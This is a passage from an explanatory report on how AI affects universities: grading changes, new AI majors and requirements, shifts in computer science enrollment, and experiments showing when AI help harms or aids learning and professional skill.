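Bans on AI are hard to enforce when students work at home, so instructors who want to know what students can do without it have to move marks from essays and homework to exams, presentations and class participation. Light finds that they have done this only a little. By fall 2025 the weight of essays had fallen 11 percent from its 2022 level, for example from 40 points out of 100 to about 36, and the weight of participation and presentations had risen by about 7 percent.

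Light compares this with the pandemic, when remote teaching also made it hard to know who had done the work. Within one semester, courses cut the share of the grade from exams by about 2.1 percentage points and raised the share from homework by 1.8 points, and the change lasted for years. He describes the response to ChatGPT as an order of magnitude smaller.

That may overstate the contrast, since the 11 percent cut is relative to the weight of essays, while the pandemic shift in exams is in points of the whole grade. If essays made up a tenth of the average grade in 2022, the cut is 1.1 points, about half the pandemic shift, though it took three years instead of one semester. Texas universities returned to the classroom early, so the pandemic shift was probably larger elsewhere in the country.

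Instructors can also change where students take an exam without changing its weight. In 2022–23, between 5 and 15 percent of courses had an exam that students took at home or without supervision, and the share has fallen since. Light's paper is inconsistent on whether the share is now below its pre-pandemic level. Some of these exams would probably have returned to the exam room even without AI.

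Light offers three explanations for the slow response. First, the pandemic made classroom teaching impossible, so instructors had to act at once, whereas they can still give all their old assignments despite AI, which only makes the results less informative. Second, instructors don't know whether AI will become ordinary professional equipment, which they should teach with, or undermine the skills they teach, in which case they should keep it out, and it is reasonable to wait until they know. Third, redesigning a course takes a lot of time, especially if it has many parallel classes.

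He thinks the lack of urgency accounts for much of the difference. He is less sure how much the effort of redesign matters, because instructors in exposed subjects should have the strongest reason to make that effort, but they changed their grading hardly more than other instructors did.

Another possible obstacle is that teachers may not realize how vulnerable their own courses are. *Scalable Classification of Course Information Sheets Using Large Language Models* (Verbeken, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium, where staff had an AI model read all 4,684 official descriptions of bachelor's and master's courses. The model rated 60.3 percent as a clear risk, usually because much of the grade rested on unsupervised work and the description set no rules for AI. The university then emailed teaching teams reports on their courses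 with suggested improvements. The model rated 48.2 percent of the next year's descriptions, published a few months later, as a clear risk.

Among the 3,892 courses the researchers could match across both years, the clear-risk share fell less, from 62 to 55 percent, so a good part of the overall drop came from courses that were new, discontinued or hard to match. More than three-quarters of the matched courses that the model flagged as a clear risk in the first year were still flagged in the second.

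Even the smaller improvement is uncertain. Almost every team got an email, so there was no comparison group, and the model sometimes rated the same description differently on two runs. A team could also improve its rating by writing down better rules without changing how it examines students. Still, most instructors didn't rewrite their courses within a few months of being told about the problem, which fits Light's view that a lack of awareness isn't what holds them back.

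### AI requirements for every student

Some universities now require all undergraduates to learn about AI. Ohio State University's AI fluency requirement starts with the class of 2029. Students learn the basics in a first-year seminar and attend hands-on workshops, and are then supposed to learn how AI applies in their own major. Purdue University's trustees approved an AI graduation requirement in December 2025, according to AcademicJobs' *The Turning Point*. The requirement covers students who entered in fall 2026. Each college sets the details, so engineering and history students won't have to show the same skills.

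It is too early to evaluate either program by its graduates, and it will still be hard later. Each requirement covers everyone who entered in a given year, so the natural comparison is with the previous class, but those students had the same AI tools and may have learned to use them anyway. Testing both classes on what they can do with AI would be more informative than counting who completed the workshops.

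Other universities add AI to courses that students already take or create optional AI courses. First-year writing classes at Harvard now cover how language models work, copyright and disinformation, ABC News reports. Peter Stone, the computer science chair at the University of Texas at Austin, has developed an introductory AI course for students from other majors. Northwestern University's music school offers a certificate in music and AI. At Eastern Mennonite University in Virginia, a music professor and a computer scientist will teach a joint class for musicians, artists and engineers.

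Stone argues that everyone needs some AI literacy, as they do mathematics, reading and writing. But schools spend a decade or more teaching those, so the comparison gives little support for teaching AI literacy in a few workshops. Purdue's idea of setting standards within each subject looks more promising, and it fits McCrory's finding that Claude users do better in fields they know.

China has gone further in making AI a compulsory subject. Zhejiang University requires AI coursework, and Tsinghua University created an interdisciplinary AI college, according to TechCrunch. Nearly 60 percent of Chinese students and faculty already use AI tools several times a day. A compulsory course there would have to teach students to recognize when the answers are wrong, because showing them how to open a chatbot can't add much.

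### What an AI major consists of

Carnegie Mellon University created the first AI bachelor's degree in 2018, according to Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 2022 with AI and Decision Making, which is now the university's second most popular major, after computer science.

The best count of AI programs is in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* by Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026). They searched the websites of 569 universities that together produced 86 percent of American computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations, which are specialized tracks within another degree, usually computer science. About 44 percent of the universities had at least one AI program. The number of majors was up from 62 about three months earlier, though some of the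 additions may be older programs that the first search missed. The count covers only programs run by computing departments, so it leaves out any that a business or humanities school runs alone.

The researchers could analyze the requirements of 66 of the majors. The table gives credits on the scale of a normal 120-credit degree, in which a typical course is worth three.

| Credits required | Average | Lowest | Highest |
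|---|---|---|---|
| Whole major | 65.5 | 36 | 106.7 |
| Specific AI courses | 18.1 | 3 | 42 |
| Computer science courses other than AI | 19.3 | 3 | 39 |

The average AI major requires about six AI courses and six in other parts of computer science. Most of the rest is mathematics, other supporting subjects and electives. But an employer can't infer much from the name of the degree, because one program requires a single AI course and another requires fourteen.

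Ninety-two percent of the majors require a general AI course, and the other 8 percent require a course in machine learning, the methods by which programs learn from data. In total, 77 percent require machine learning. Slightly more than a third require a course in deep learning, which uses large neural networks, or in language processing. About 38 percent require one in AI ethics.

AI minors require much less coursework, averaging 19 credits, of which about six are in specific AI courses. Only 24 percent require ethics, and none of the 87 minors analyzed requires both a general AI course and machine learning. Most require one particular course and let students choose the rest. A psychology or marketing student with an AI minor may know a fair amount about using AI but very little about how it works.

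### Why a new degree takes so long

Concentrations are the most common type of program, and Muzny and colleagues think this is because a department can create one within an existing degree. A new major needs several stages of approval, which can take one to two years. The proposal usually goes from the department to college and university committees, and a public university often needs state approval too.

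Missouri University of Science and Technology is at that last stage and plans to start a 120-credit AI degree in fall 2027 if the state approves it, according to KBIA's *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree* (2026). Catalog schedules add to the delay. UT Austin has added six bachelor's degrees and 13 minors to a catalog that runs from 2026 to 2028, according to UT Austin News' *UT Adds New Undergraduate Majors and Minors for 2026-2028 Catalog* (2026). A department that just missed that edition may have to wait two years for the next.

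### Whether AI degrees go out of date

Critics of AI degrees say the content will be outdated before the first students graduate, and the timetable supports their concern. If Missouri's degree starts on time, its first students will graduate in spring 2031 with a curriculum that staff designed in 2026 or earlier. AI agents have improved so quickly since 2025 that nobody designing a course today knows what agents will be able to do in 2031.

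How much staff must revise an AI degree as the field changes depends on what it requires. Probability and methods for testing a model on data it hasn't seen were useful in 2018 and still are. Lessons on how to phrase requests to a particular chatbot may be out of date within a year. In the average AI major, compulsory AI courses make up about 15 percent of the degree, and many of them teach general methods. In the program with 42 credits of compulsory AI, the share is 35 percent, so its staff have much more to revise.

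Technical degrees can keep paying well even as their content becomes outdated, as Deming and Noray found for computing and engineering. But those graduates had studied broad subjects, and an AI major with little general computer science could become outdated faster.

Syracuse University justifies its new, separate AI degrees by saying that AI systems are now specialized enough for focused study, according to The College Fix's *To meet 144% spike in demand, Syracuse launches specialized AI degrees* (2026). At the University of California, San Diego, about one in five applications to the computer science department over two years were for its AI major, which covers machine learning, algorithms and the social effects of AI (TechSpot). San Diego was the only University of California campus with an AI major in 2025 and the only one where computer science enrollment grew, Built In reports. This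 is only one campus, however, and the AI label may mainly have drawn students who would otherwise have chosen computer science elsewhere.

The popularity of AI majors is weak evidence of what their graduates gain. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 104 people earned AI bachelor's degrees in 2023, at 19 universities. That is far too few to compare their jobs with those of computer science graduates, and most AI majors have not yet produced a full class.

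For most students, an AI concentration within a computer science degree looks safer than a separate AI degree. It can include the same AI courses, the department can change it more quickly, and employers already know the degree's name. A fashionable name can become a liability. Neumont University became the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017, when the subject was booming, and changed back in 2025 (MarketWatch).

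Another way to reduce the risk is to teach subjects that don't depend on current technology. The University of Maryland is starting two AI degrees, one technical and one on the human side of AI (University of Maryland's *UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI* (2026)). Questions about who is responsible for an automated decision will probably still be open in 2031, but for the second degree, the university has to show that employers will pay for people who can discuss them.

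### Computing courses when AI writes the code

The criticism that courses go out of date also applies to ordinary computer science. Programming teachers used to set a problem and run students' code against a set of tests. AI can now pass most such tests for beginners, so a correct program written at home no longer shows that a student can program.

One response is to test whether students can check and correct AI-written code, a skill Reinman at UCLA said they still need. For example, instead of asking a class to write a program that sorts a bookkeeper's bank entries into income and expenses, an instructor could hand out an AI-written version that passes every supplied test but counts a loan as income. In a supervised room, students would have to find the mistake, write a test that would have caught it, and explain the correction. To do this, they need to know what the program is supposed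 to do and follow how it works, because its output can look tidy and still be wrong.

It is harder to say how many departments have made such changes. In Light's sample, grading changed only slightly even in the most exposed subjects, including computer science, though his figures would miss an instructor who kept the same exam weight and replaced the questions. The Cavalier Daily's *University Computer Science department remains hopeful in the age of AI* (2026) reports that professors and students at the University of Virginia say AI is reshaping how they teach and learn computer science without reducing the value of the degree. Both groups have an interest in the degree keeping its value.

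Beginners may also need to write a lot of code themselves before they can spot errors in someone else's. If so, departments that move students too quickly to reviewing AI-written code could leave them unable to do it. Experiments on learning are a more direct test of this than syllabi.

About every ten years the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international computing society, helps issue guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest full edition, CS2023, recommends that AI take up 12 of the 270 hours of core teaching (4.4 percent), up from none in the 2013 edition. The AI hours cover basic issues in the field, search methods, ways of representing knowledge, machine learning, and AI's uses and effects on society.

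CS2023 leaves some AI topics outside the core, including language processing and software agents, the two closest to the tools that now write code. This was reasonable, because the task force was writing for departments of every size and did much of the work before those tools were any good. But if a new edition continues to appear every ten years, the next will arrive around 2033.

Muzny and colleagues could find no record of a university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. Some computer scientists at liberal arts colleges argue that no single model can suit every kind of department, and propose a process for adapting the guidelines to each college's aims. One study found that AI courses around the world matched CS2023 well, but it only counted words and grouped courses with similar names, so it can't show what the courses teach.

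The Computing Research Association, whose members include university computing departments in North America, brought together dozens of educators through its Level UP AI initiative and published a report in 2025 on how universities can increase their capacity to teach AI. Capacity is a constraint because a small department may have nobody who can teach machine learning. In Muzny and colleagues' count, more than half of the departments with fewer than 25 computer science graduates a year had no AI program, though they may still offer individual AI courses.

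Individual courses change slowly even without such limits. Light (2024), in *Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses*, studied the catalogs of 453 American universities and found that 65 percent of the upper-level courses offered in 2022–23 were at least ten years old. Course descriptions rarely changed much after the first year. New material came in mostly through new courses, so universities may add many AI courses while leaving existing ones unchanged. However, the same catalog description, such as "Introduction to databases", could cover entirely different material in 2012 and 2026.

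### Departments that grow and shrink slowly

Light used the same catalogs to measure how universities respond when student demand for a subject changes. Enrollment doesn't fully reflect demand, because students can't enroll in classes that are full or don't exist, so he used job growth in the occupations linked to each subject to identify changes in demand. When demand changed by 10 percent, universities changed the number of courses by only 2.6 percent and the number of sections (separate classes of the same course) by 6.0 percent.

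At Light's rates, a department that teaches 100 courses in 200 sections of 30 students each would respond to a 10 percent fall in demand by dropping two or three courses and 12 sections, leaving about 29 students in each remaining section. In practice it would probably cut less, because universities respond less to falling demand than to growing demand. Public universities respond less than private ones in both cases. Universities with more tenured professors also seem slower to cut courses but, if anything, quicker to add them in growing fields.

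A weak response isn't necessarily wrong. Light thinks the ideal is probably between no change and a fully proportional change, because hiring takes time and students' preferences can reverse. After a boom, a slow response also benefits the students who remain, because their courses are less crowded. At the University of Michigan, nearly 1,200 undergraduates took one core programming course in early 2024. A teaching aide told MarketWatch that students got five minutes of help each while a hundred others waited.

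Michigan has since seen one of the sharpest declines. Its computer science majors rose from 748 in fall 2013 to 2,503 in fall 2023, but MarketWatch reports that enrollment is now down 48 percent. If that is measured from the peak, about 1,300 students are left, still far more than in 2013. The department struggled with the numbers at the peak and took steps to limit them, so students' fear of AI may not explain the whole decline. Berkeley's department more clearly attributes its decline to such limits. A University of California database shows computer science enrollment there falling 21 percent, which the department says came from limits on how many students it could take (*At Berkeley, the enrollment dip has come from a supply-side constraint*).

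Computer science was once the largest major at Washington University in St. Louis. During the boom that began in 2013, students faced long waiting lists and the department struggled to find enough professors, according to its chair, Roch Guérin. Enrollment dropped steeply in 2025–26, and the department cut teaching assistant positions (Student Life's *Computer science major sees a decline in major enrollment* (2026)). These positions are usually the easiest to cut because students hold them for only a term or a year at a time. They also give students practice in finding mistakes in other people's programs.

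Northwestern's computer science staff doubled during the boom, but the number of incoming majors has started to shrink, ABC News reports. The department is using its spare teachers to teach more students from other majors. It is also simplifying the entry requirements for its AI and machine learning classes and adding an AI major alongside a popular minor. Its chair, Samir Khuller, is trying to hire three more professors. This approach depends on other students continuing to want AI classes, and a physics student who takes one machine learning course will learn less computer science than a major would.

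More cuts are probably coming, because the drop in new computer science majors has not yet fully reduced total enrollment. Among departments that the Computing Research Association surveys, the number of new majors fell 12.9 percent in 2025, while total enrollment fell only 4.1 percent.

Harvey Mudd College in California shows how hard it is to move faculty posts between subjects. By 2023, about half of its roughly 200 graduates a year were in computer science, up from about 25 a decade earlier. Its president, Maria Klawe, expanded enrollment from about 800 to 900 students so that the college could hire ten more professors, almost all of them in computer science. She called this the most controversial thing she did there, according to Times Higher Education's *Demand for computer science courses tests US campuses*. She thought it would have been politically worse to leave posts empty instead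 in engineering, physics, biology and chemistry, where the number of majors had fallen. If computer science shrinks there as it has elsewhere, the next president may face the same choice about the computer science posts she added.

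## Experiments on whether people learn a skill while using AI

Researchers test whether AI help leaves beginners with less skill by letting some of them practice with AI, then comparing their unaided work with that of beginners who practiced without it.

### Practice with answers on request

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practicing mathematics. One group had a GPT-4 chatbot that answered whatever they asked. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The control group had only the usual materials, such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without help.

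During practice, students with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group, and those with the tutor did 127 percent better. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the 17 percent gap to 0.19 standard deviations. The gap is about 5 points out of 100, since the control group seems to have averaged about 31.

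The tutor avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook, despite doing more than twice as well on practice problems. The tutor's instructions also included the solutions, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the trial's first preprint. The tutor's advantage over the plain chatbot may therefore come partly from being right more often, not only from holding back answers.

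*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. This is a large difference (0.74 standard deviations), and it was greatest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

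In the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects that people treat the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The quiz covered one library, minutes after people first used it. The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn more than the tasks required. New employees under deadline pressure may be in much the same position, though.

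### Trials in which AI helped people learn

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a good class in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Students either worked through a lesson with the tutor or solved problems with classmates in a session where the teacher gave feedback. The students with the tutor learned more in less time.

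The tutor encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, according to KQED, and Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he had prepared for the class. Both groups did the same activities, but students using the tutor got feedback individually and worked at their own pace. The trial compares two ways of teaching a lesson that an experienced teacher designed, so it doesn't show that a student with a chatbot and no course would do as well.

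A larger trial suggests that the benefits aren't limited to Harvard. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks or continued as usual. In an analysis of 1,423 pupils, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial, so the company was testing its own product.

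Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group scored 56.3 percent and the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later the ChatGPT group was still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

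Students with AI broke the rules more often during the first test, which makes its result less reliable. Excluding those who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is more reliable.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomized trials with students, including the Turkish one, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. The data are consistent with a gain between 0.08 and 0.29. On average, then, access to AI helped students a little, but the trials included both tutors that withhold answers and chatbots that supply them.

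### Effort, feedback and tests without help

Contractor and Reyes explain the mixed results with a model of a student who reads about a topic and writes an essay on it. Both activities produce knowledge:

$$\text{knowledge} = (\text{return to reading} \times \text{reading effort}) + (\text{return to writing} \times \text{writing effort})$$

Suppose a student puts 6 units of effort into reading and 10 into writing, and each unit adds one point of knowledge, for a total of 16. If AI explains difficult passages, each unit of reading might add 1.25 points. Reading is now more worthwhile, so she might do 7.5 units of it and end with about 19 points. But if AI also writes the essay, her grade no longer depends on her own work, so she might do only 5 units of reading and 4 of writing and end with about 10 points, even with the same explanations.

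The programmers' results fit this account. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The assistant could have removed this frustrating work, but it gave them practice, which is probably why they did so much better on the questions about finding errors.

People learn less from effort if they never find out whether they were right. The Harvard tutor gave feedback after each attempt. Feedback can also get worse when teachers use AI. FutureEd reports that in a 2026 study by Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial, students whose teachers relied on AI scored lower on final exams. The harm was greatest among students whose teachers were already weak.

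Tests without AI are useful partly because people judge their own learning badly. Middlebury students who used AI and those who didn't rated their knowledge about equally, although their test scores differed. Those who hadn't used AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain.

If lost effort explains the harm, getting people to put more effort into their work with AI should reduce it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some of them toward more effort, for example with a tutor that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, the steered learners later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests than the other learners.

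The other two experiments found no learning benefit. At the Technical University of Munich, an AI tutor designed to guide programming students and unrestricted ChatGPT both improved students' work on an exercise, but neither group learned more than students without AI. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on using ChatGPT made students less likely to paste in the questions but did not raise their exam scores.

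Making students work alone before using AI doesn't always help them learn. In an experiment in Berlin, 334 university students studied two economics texts. Compared with students who had only the texts, those who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher, and those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The tutor drew on the same texts, so asking it questions may have taken enough effort for students to learn.

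### Ways of using AI that kept learning intact

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use. The last row shows the group without AI.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
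| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| No AI | 26 | 25 min | 67% |

Programmers who asked AI for help understanding did about as well as those without AI, and those who asked only about concepts took barely longer than those who handed everything over to it. The groups are tiny, so the 86 percent result for two people means very little. Programmers who repeatedly asked AI to fix errors did worst and took the longest. This is the least obvious result because their approach looks like hard work, but they weren't working out what was wrong themselves.

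Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar split in a much larger group. In their second experiment, 585 people recruited online solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. After 11 problems, the AI was removed without warning and everyone got three more. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the control group. An earlier version found a much larger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but it probably screened out more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group.

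Among the people with AI, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Once the AI was gone, people who had asked for answers had a skip rate of 13 percent, compared with 7 percent in the control group. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so students with a grade at stake might give up less easily.

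The difference between the hint and answer groups may also partly reflect who chose each kind of help. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89 percent of the problems, well above the control group, although both groups had practiced without help. They were probably more able, more motivated or lucky. People who asked for hints may differ from others in the same way, although all the groups did about equally well on a short test at the start.

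At Middlebury, the students who had AI do the work handed in the best essays, 1.5 standard deviations above the control group. A week later, writing without AI, they had lost that advantage. But this group was only about six people, 9 percent of the students who used AI. The four experiments in which steering worked are better evidence that the way of using AI matters, because participants were randomly assigned to each version.

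### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The experiments so far were on people learning something new. Deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already has, is a different risk. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) used records from four Polish centers to compare colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

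The doctors might have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out. But nobody assigned doctors or centers to AI at random, and the before and after periods were the same for every doctor. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a general trend, the season or a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the fall. The fall remained after adjusting for known differences between patients. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

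In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
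|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point after adjustment for differences between patients, so there was no clear sign of lost skill or, among the less experienced doctors, of lasting improvement. But the study is too small to rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

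Experience may protect people in other professions too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers can probably compare the AI's draft with many earlier drafts and notice what is new, whereas junior lawyers have far fewer to compare it with.

### From one lesson to years of training

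Most of the trials measure what people know after an hour or a few weeks, while a degree takes years and an apprenticeship in a profession often takes longer. Over that time, small losses could add up, or learners could catch up when they need the skill. Lab studies also fix the time available, whereas a student who finishes an essay in half the time outside the lab might use the rest to study another subject or not study at all. The total effect on learning depends on how students use the time saved.

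In the longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary school pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. Six months after starting, AI users scored 18 percent higher on homework and took 45 minutes per assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20 percent lower on monthly exams. On entrance exams for high school and college, the full loss of 18 to 24 percent took about two years to appear, so short trials may understate the harm.

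The losses are surprisingly large. The monthly fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take a pupil from the middle of the class to near the bottom tenth, although the fall is about half that size when each subject is measured separately, which is the more common method. Pupils weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so a pupil who was losing interest in school may have started using it for that reason and would have fallen behind anyway. By June 2025 about 80 percent of pupils used AI, so the comparison group is an unusual minority.

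About 81 percent of the AI users finished homework faster than even the fastest pupils without AI and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. These users account for most of the loss in exam results. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils did about as well in exams. The loss after five months of use fell from around 25 percent in early 2023 to around 16 percent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

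*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform and found that students now rush through problems that AI can solve, but only when unsupervised. They later do worse on that material in supervised tests. The platform doesn't record who used AI, so the researchers infer it from the students' speed.

Experiments with longer follow-up are starting to appear. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), undergraduates attempted problems with AI support before a lesson, then were randomly assigned to different kinds of practice and tested again over seven weeks. The early gains lasted only if the later practice had a suitable structure.

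The AI in most of these studies is also old. The Turkish students used GPT-4 and the programmers used GPT-4o, whereas students in late 2026 can give a whole project to an agent. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many studies, found that neither the model version nor the length of the course made a significant difference, but it compared chatbots only with slightly better chatbots. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because people don't have to think about what to ask at each step. Better models can also explain things better, so the gap in learning between good and bad ways of using AI may widen.

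### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Calculators have made many people worse at mental arithmetic, and few of them mind. Shen and Tamkin think programmers will have less need to remember the exact form of each command, so they left questions on writing code out of the quiz. The AI group still did worse, and the gap was widest on the skill people need most when checking AI's code.

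Whether a skill is safe to lose depends largely on how often the tool makes mistakes and on what people later need the skill to learn. AI may be as reliable at fractions as a calculator, which is almost never wrong, but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that children who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics. The slow decline in the Chinese exam results could have a similar cause, since pupils who skipped last term's exercises would find this term's lessons harder. Forgetting how to divide fractions probably matters little to a 40-year-old, but a 12-year-old who never learned may be unable to follow algebra.

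As AI improves, more skills will become like mental arithmetic, which people can leave to a machine. Remembering Trio's commands may already be one of them, and it would be odd to make programmers keep practicing them only because earlier programmers had to. Colonoscopy is a harder case. A hospital that always uses the software might accept that its doctors find less without it, as long as doctor and software together find more than the doctor used to find alone. In Norway, the software didn't help experienced doctors find more, so any loss of skill would have hurt patients with no benefit to offset it.

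## Whether enough people are being trained to check AI's work

A hospital can accept doctors who find less without their software if somebody notices when the software is wrong. The worry that too few people will be able to do this depends on four claims: checking AI's work takes expertise, people have gained that expertise through study and then years of junior work, AI is weakening both, and AI is producing more and more work to check. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) similarly argues that today's productivity gains depend on senior workers who built their judgment before AI existed, and that too few people are learning enough to replace them.

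### How much a checker has to know

Brookings cites a field experiment in which AI made management consultants faster and better at most tasks. On a task the AI couldn't solve, consultants who used it did about 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't, because they followed its confident answer and didn't know enough to see the mistake. Light similarly says in Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different* that workers need to know how to do what AI does for them to judge the result.

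Checking AI's work takes less training when there is an outside test of the answer. A bookkeeper's client can check that the software's closing balance matches the bank statement without knowing any accounting. But noticing that a loan is in the wrong column takes training, because the balance is the same either way.

The evidence that junior work builds expertise is indirect. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites a study of a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers got more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. This supports working near experts but doesn't show that the routine tasks themselves taught anything. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the tasks matter too, because people develop judgment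 by struggling with methods, data and cases.

Firms have hired fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, computing departments have lost students, and people who let AI do their practice work tend to learn less. But the number of radiologists is growing and health degrees are gaining students, so any shortage of people who can check AI's work will differ a lot between fields.

### Operators and pilots who have to take over

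Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a version of this problem in industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. A practiced operator can bring the process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. A practiced operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong.

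Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching can't fully replace practice because operators' knowledge grows through use and feedback. She described a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

Even a motivated person can't keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can do little more than judge whether those decisions look acceptable. In a later paper that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged these problems still unresolved.

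Airline pilots are the best-studied case. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two ever practiced with all the aids off.

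The pilots' mental skills had declined more. When they flew by hand along a route that the flight computer supplied, they missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments on arrival, by about 730 feet on average. When they had to navigate without the computer, they missed 5 of 32, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. They also had trouble recognizing instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the warning system. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks.

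The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown manually, so it can't prove that automation caused the weakness. But all 16 pilots had learned the older way of navigating and none had practiced it recently, which fits Bainbridge's account. Similarly, a programmer who hands her coding to AI might remember how to write a loop long after she has lost track of how the whole system fits together.

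Regulators took the problem seriously but acted slowly. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. That July an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the speed drop. In November the FAA published a binding rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, which puts more emphasis on manual handling in pilot training and adds stall recovery.

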